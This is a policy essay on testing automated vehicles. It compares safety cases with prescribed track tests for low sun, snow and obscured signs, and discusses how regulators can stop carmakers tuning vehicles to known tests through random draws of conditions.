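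The maker chooses which of the listed scenarios are relevant to the car's ODD. The authority can add more from within the ODD, and it sets the pass marks. The maker also declares the smallest road user the car can detect, and testers place an object of that size in several spots, including behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The authority needs to check that this size is small enough, because a car that passes with a dummy the size of a ten-year-old might still miss a toddler.

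The regulation doesn't specify how much of a sensor to cover in the covered-sensor test, which is an important omission. A tester who covers the whole lens would check only the easier case, since thin ice was more dangerous than thick ice in the FHWA's tests. The authority could fix this by asking for runs with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the lens covered.

The same tests would be harder to use for robotaxis. The parking system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, which is realistic at 30 km/h. With the same reaction time and grip as in the earlier examples, a car stops from that speed in about 10 metres on a dry road and 18 on new snow. A robotaxi on a main road needs far more distance, and stopping where it is doesn't always solve the problem.

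### The United States, China and other countries

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the UN approach is poorly suited to the American system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards must be objective and measurable so that a manufacturer can determine whether its vehicle complies. A safety case is a set of documents that someone has to judge, and the Alliance thinks it would fit better in a separate reporting rule.

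NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance on ADSs. It opened a year-long consultation in July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters. Roadworks would have their own chapter, but weather and light would not. The guidance could still cover them under what an ADS should be able to do, or under testing methods. Even detailed guidance on snow would be voluntary. States also have their own rules for testing on public roads, including different permits and requirements for safety drivers.

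The Chinese government is preparing mandatory national standards based on the UN regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will add more detailed technical requirements for systems at Levels 3 and 4. If these include a test in low sun or snow, every maker that wants to sell in China will have to prepare for it, and other countries could adopt the method.

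Elsewhere, the rules for granting permission vary widely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In Japan, local public safety commissions have granted permits for driverless services since 2023. South Korea has national safety standards for Level 3 vehicles and gives temporary permits for trials. Singapore comes closest to a driving test, since vehicles must pass an assessment on a closed course before trials on public roads. Because Singapore is tropical, its assessment doesn't need to cover snow, but low sun and overgrown signs do occur there.

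### What prescribed tests would add

Consumer Reports and the carmakers disagree about much of the UN draft, but both object that it doesn't define how to measure its central standard, the competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria that makers can certify their cars against and NHTSA can check. The carmakers' group, the Alliance, also wants objective, scenario-based measures and acceptance criteria, but thinks they need more research.

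A published test in low sun could meet both demands. The maker would run it and certify the result, and NHTSA could repeat it on a car of its own. According to the Alliance, NHTSA has said that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist". That is a good reason to wait before writing a complete standard for automated driving, but a weaker reason not to test whether a vehicle stops for a pedestrian in front of the sun, because NHTSA has already written a pedestrian test for automatic braking.

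Prescribed tests would also make results comparable. Without a common definition, two makers could both report success "in glare" in their safety cases after testing in very different conditions. A maker could describe midday runs like the FHWA's as glare tests without lying, and a busy assessor might not check the time of day. A rule that the sun must be below 15° and nearly in line with the lane would prevent this.

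Public trust is a further argument for prescribing tests. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% somewhat supported it. The test would ensure that a vehicle detects and responds to vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would. This support doesn't show that people would prefer a fixed test to a thorough safety case. Respondents may also have pictured something like an eye test, which would be much easier than a track test in snow.

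The strongest reason to prescribe tests is that they set a minimum that no maker can avoid by argument. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the maker alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. A maker can always argue that missing a pedestrian in glare hardly affects overall risk, but it would find it much harder to dismiss a test in which the authority's staff saw its vehicle knock over a dummy.

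Supporters of safety cases can reply that a simple pass may reassure people too much. For example, buyers could not tell from IIHS's daylight ratings for pedestrian braking how the cars performed in the dark. Similarly, a pass on a fixed test in low sun could lead people to believe wrongly that a vehicle had been shown to be safe in snow, unless the authority publishes exactly which conditions the vehicle passed in.

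### Why safety cases are still needed

A safety case can cover far more than any list of tests, because the maker has to consider the conditions its own vehicle will meet, including combinations that no authority has thought of. The safety case can also include evidence that a track cannot provide, such as how often the vehicle meets low sun on its routes. A prescribed test that ignores where and when a vehicle is designed to operate could waste weeks on conditions it will never face.

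Making the tests depend on the ODD would address the last point. A vehicle that drives only at night could skip the low-sun test, and one that serves snowy cities would face several tests in snow. Under the EU's parking rules, the authority and the maker already adapt the listed scenarios to the ODD. But the authority should have the final say, or a maker could dismiss an inconvenient test as irrelevant.

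A more serious problem is that fixed tests can become outdated. In November 2026, four years after IIHS introduced its night test, a UN group on automatic braking agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group plans for its new requirements to enter into force in September 2028, with transitional periods until 2030 or 2031. A low-sun test that went through the same process could arrive after carmakers had replaced today's cameras.

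Regulators could shorten this delay by putting the duty to pass in the regulation and the test conditions in a separate list. They could review the list every year and give makers, say, 12 months' notice of changes. This would be harder under American law, which requires public consultation and analyses for new rules. The tests behind a consumer rating can change faster, and the Alliance itself suggests that NHTSA might use its rating programme for a basic assessment of ADSs.

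Better crash reports would help regulators decide which tests to add. Consumer Reports wants makers to report whether the automated driving system was outside the conditions it was designed for, whether it had asked a person to intervene, and how many miles the vehicles had driven. The sun's position, snow depth and the state of the sensors would be just as useful for choosing test conditions.

Another proposal would regulate how companies develop their AI. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Netherlands has suggested a management system covering training data, testing, changes and monitoring. This would avoid the need for AI tests specific to each product and for a new approval after each model update, which is attractive for software that changes every few weeks. But the carmakers' Alliance makes a good objection in its comments on safety management, which say that regulating a process depends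 on people's judgement and does not itself set a minimum level of safety. A company can follow an excellent process and still produce a car that fails to detect a child at sunset.

The Alliance opposes government review before deployment, claiming that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the UN draft expects. That claim also supports simple physical tests, because anyone can see whether a car stopped at a half-covered stop sign, while checking whether a simulator scatters sunlight correctly takes rare expertise. Track tests are still expensive, and the licensing authority would need experts to choose the conditions and interpret a failure.

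Carmakers also fear requirements that no vehicle could meet. Under the draft global regulation, the driving behaviour of an ADS "shall not cause collisions", and the Alliance objects that this ignores inherent limits such as obscured sensors. The objection is reasonable, because a passing lorry can throw a sheet of slush over a car without warning. But when snow builds up over 20 minutes, the vehicle has time to detect it and slow down. A prescribed test could distinguish the two cases, whereas a blanket rule or a blanket exception would not.

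### Tuning to the test

Makers will prepare for any test that decides whether they can sell a vehicle. Authorities want some of this preparation because it also makes the vehicle safer on real roads. For example, a maker might fit a better lens or train its software on thousands of sunsets to pass a low-sun test.

A prescribed test is a problem if the vehicle improves only on that test. If the rule always used the same dummy in a dark coat, crossing from the right with the sun at 10°, the maker could lower the vehicle's detection threshold for dark shapes on the right of the image until it passed every time. The vehicle might then miss a cyclist in a pale jacket coming from the left, and brake for shadows on the right.

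Manufacturers could also cheat deliberately. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. An ADS tracks its position to within centimetres, so its software could easily recognise a well-known test track. It could also detect a test by recognising a standard dummy. Testers can make this harder by changing tracks or running some tests on a public street closed to traffic.

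Safety cases can have a similar problem, because the maker chooses much of the evidence. It could test a vehicle on fifteen evenings, report the ten on which it did well, and describe the other five as development work. Registering the tests in advance or giving the authority all the results would prevent some of this selective reporting, but neither would help if the maker never tested the condition in which its vehicle fails.

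### Drawing the details at random

An authority can discourage manufacturers from tuning their cars to a few known test conditions by publishing a range of conditions and drawing the actual ones from it shortly before the test, as Euro NCAP does with some of its variations.

Suppose the authority publishes 20 conditions and draws 5. A maker that prepared its vehicle for only 10 of them, and would fail the rest, passes only if all 5 come from those 10. The chance of that is

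(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 1.6%

So a draw makes it very risky to ignore half the list, but it is much less likely to reveal a narrow weakness. If the vehicle fails in only 2 of the 20 conditions, a draw of 5 misses both 55% of the time, and a draw of 10 still misses both 24% of the time. The authority should therefore always include the most dangerous conditions and use the draw for the rest.

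Random draws also make results less comparable, because one vehicle may get easy conditions and another hard ones. Including the same core tests for every vehicle reduces this problem. Natural weather adds more variation, because an authority can't schedule a snowfall of two centimetres an hour. It can still draw the dummy's position and clothing at random on whichever snowy day arrives, and measure the snowfall.

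A rule on these lines might include three tests:

| Test | Same for every vehicle | Drawn before the runs | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in low sun | Real sun below 15°, nearly in line with the lane; no contact | Side the dummy comes from, its clothes, wet or dry road | All that drive by day |
| Partly covered stop sign | Sign missing from the vehicle's map; the vehicle stops at the line | Leaves or snow, and which part of the sign they hide, up to half | All that use roads with stop signs |
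| Snow in the middle of a trip | Clear road leading into natural snow; the vehicle drives on or stops safely, depending on its ODD | Where the snow begins, and whether a dummy car follows | All that operate where snow can fall |

Each test would also need a minimum speed. The safety case would cover everything else, including other speeds, heavier snow and combinations of conditions. The maker would have to explain in it any failures on the track, including any it fixed before retesting.

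Some of the limits in the table are guesses. For example, nobody has published enough results to show whether good vehicles can read a stop sign half covered in snow, so an authority should try the tests on several vehicles before making them compulsory. The EU described parking as the first step in lifting its limit on vehicle numbers, and robotaxis are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year. It could collect results from these smaller fleets and settle the pass marks before it allows unlimited numbers.
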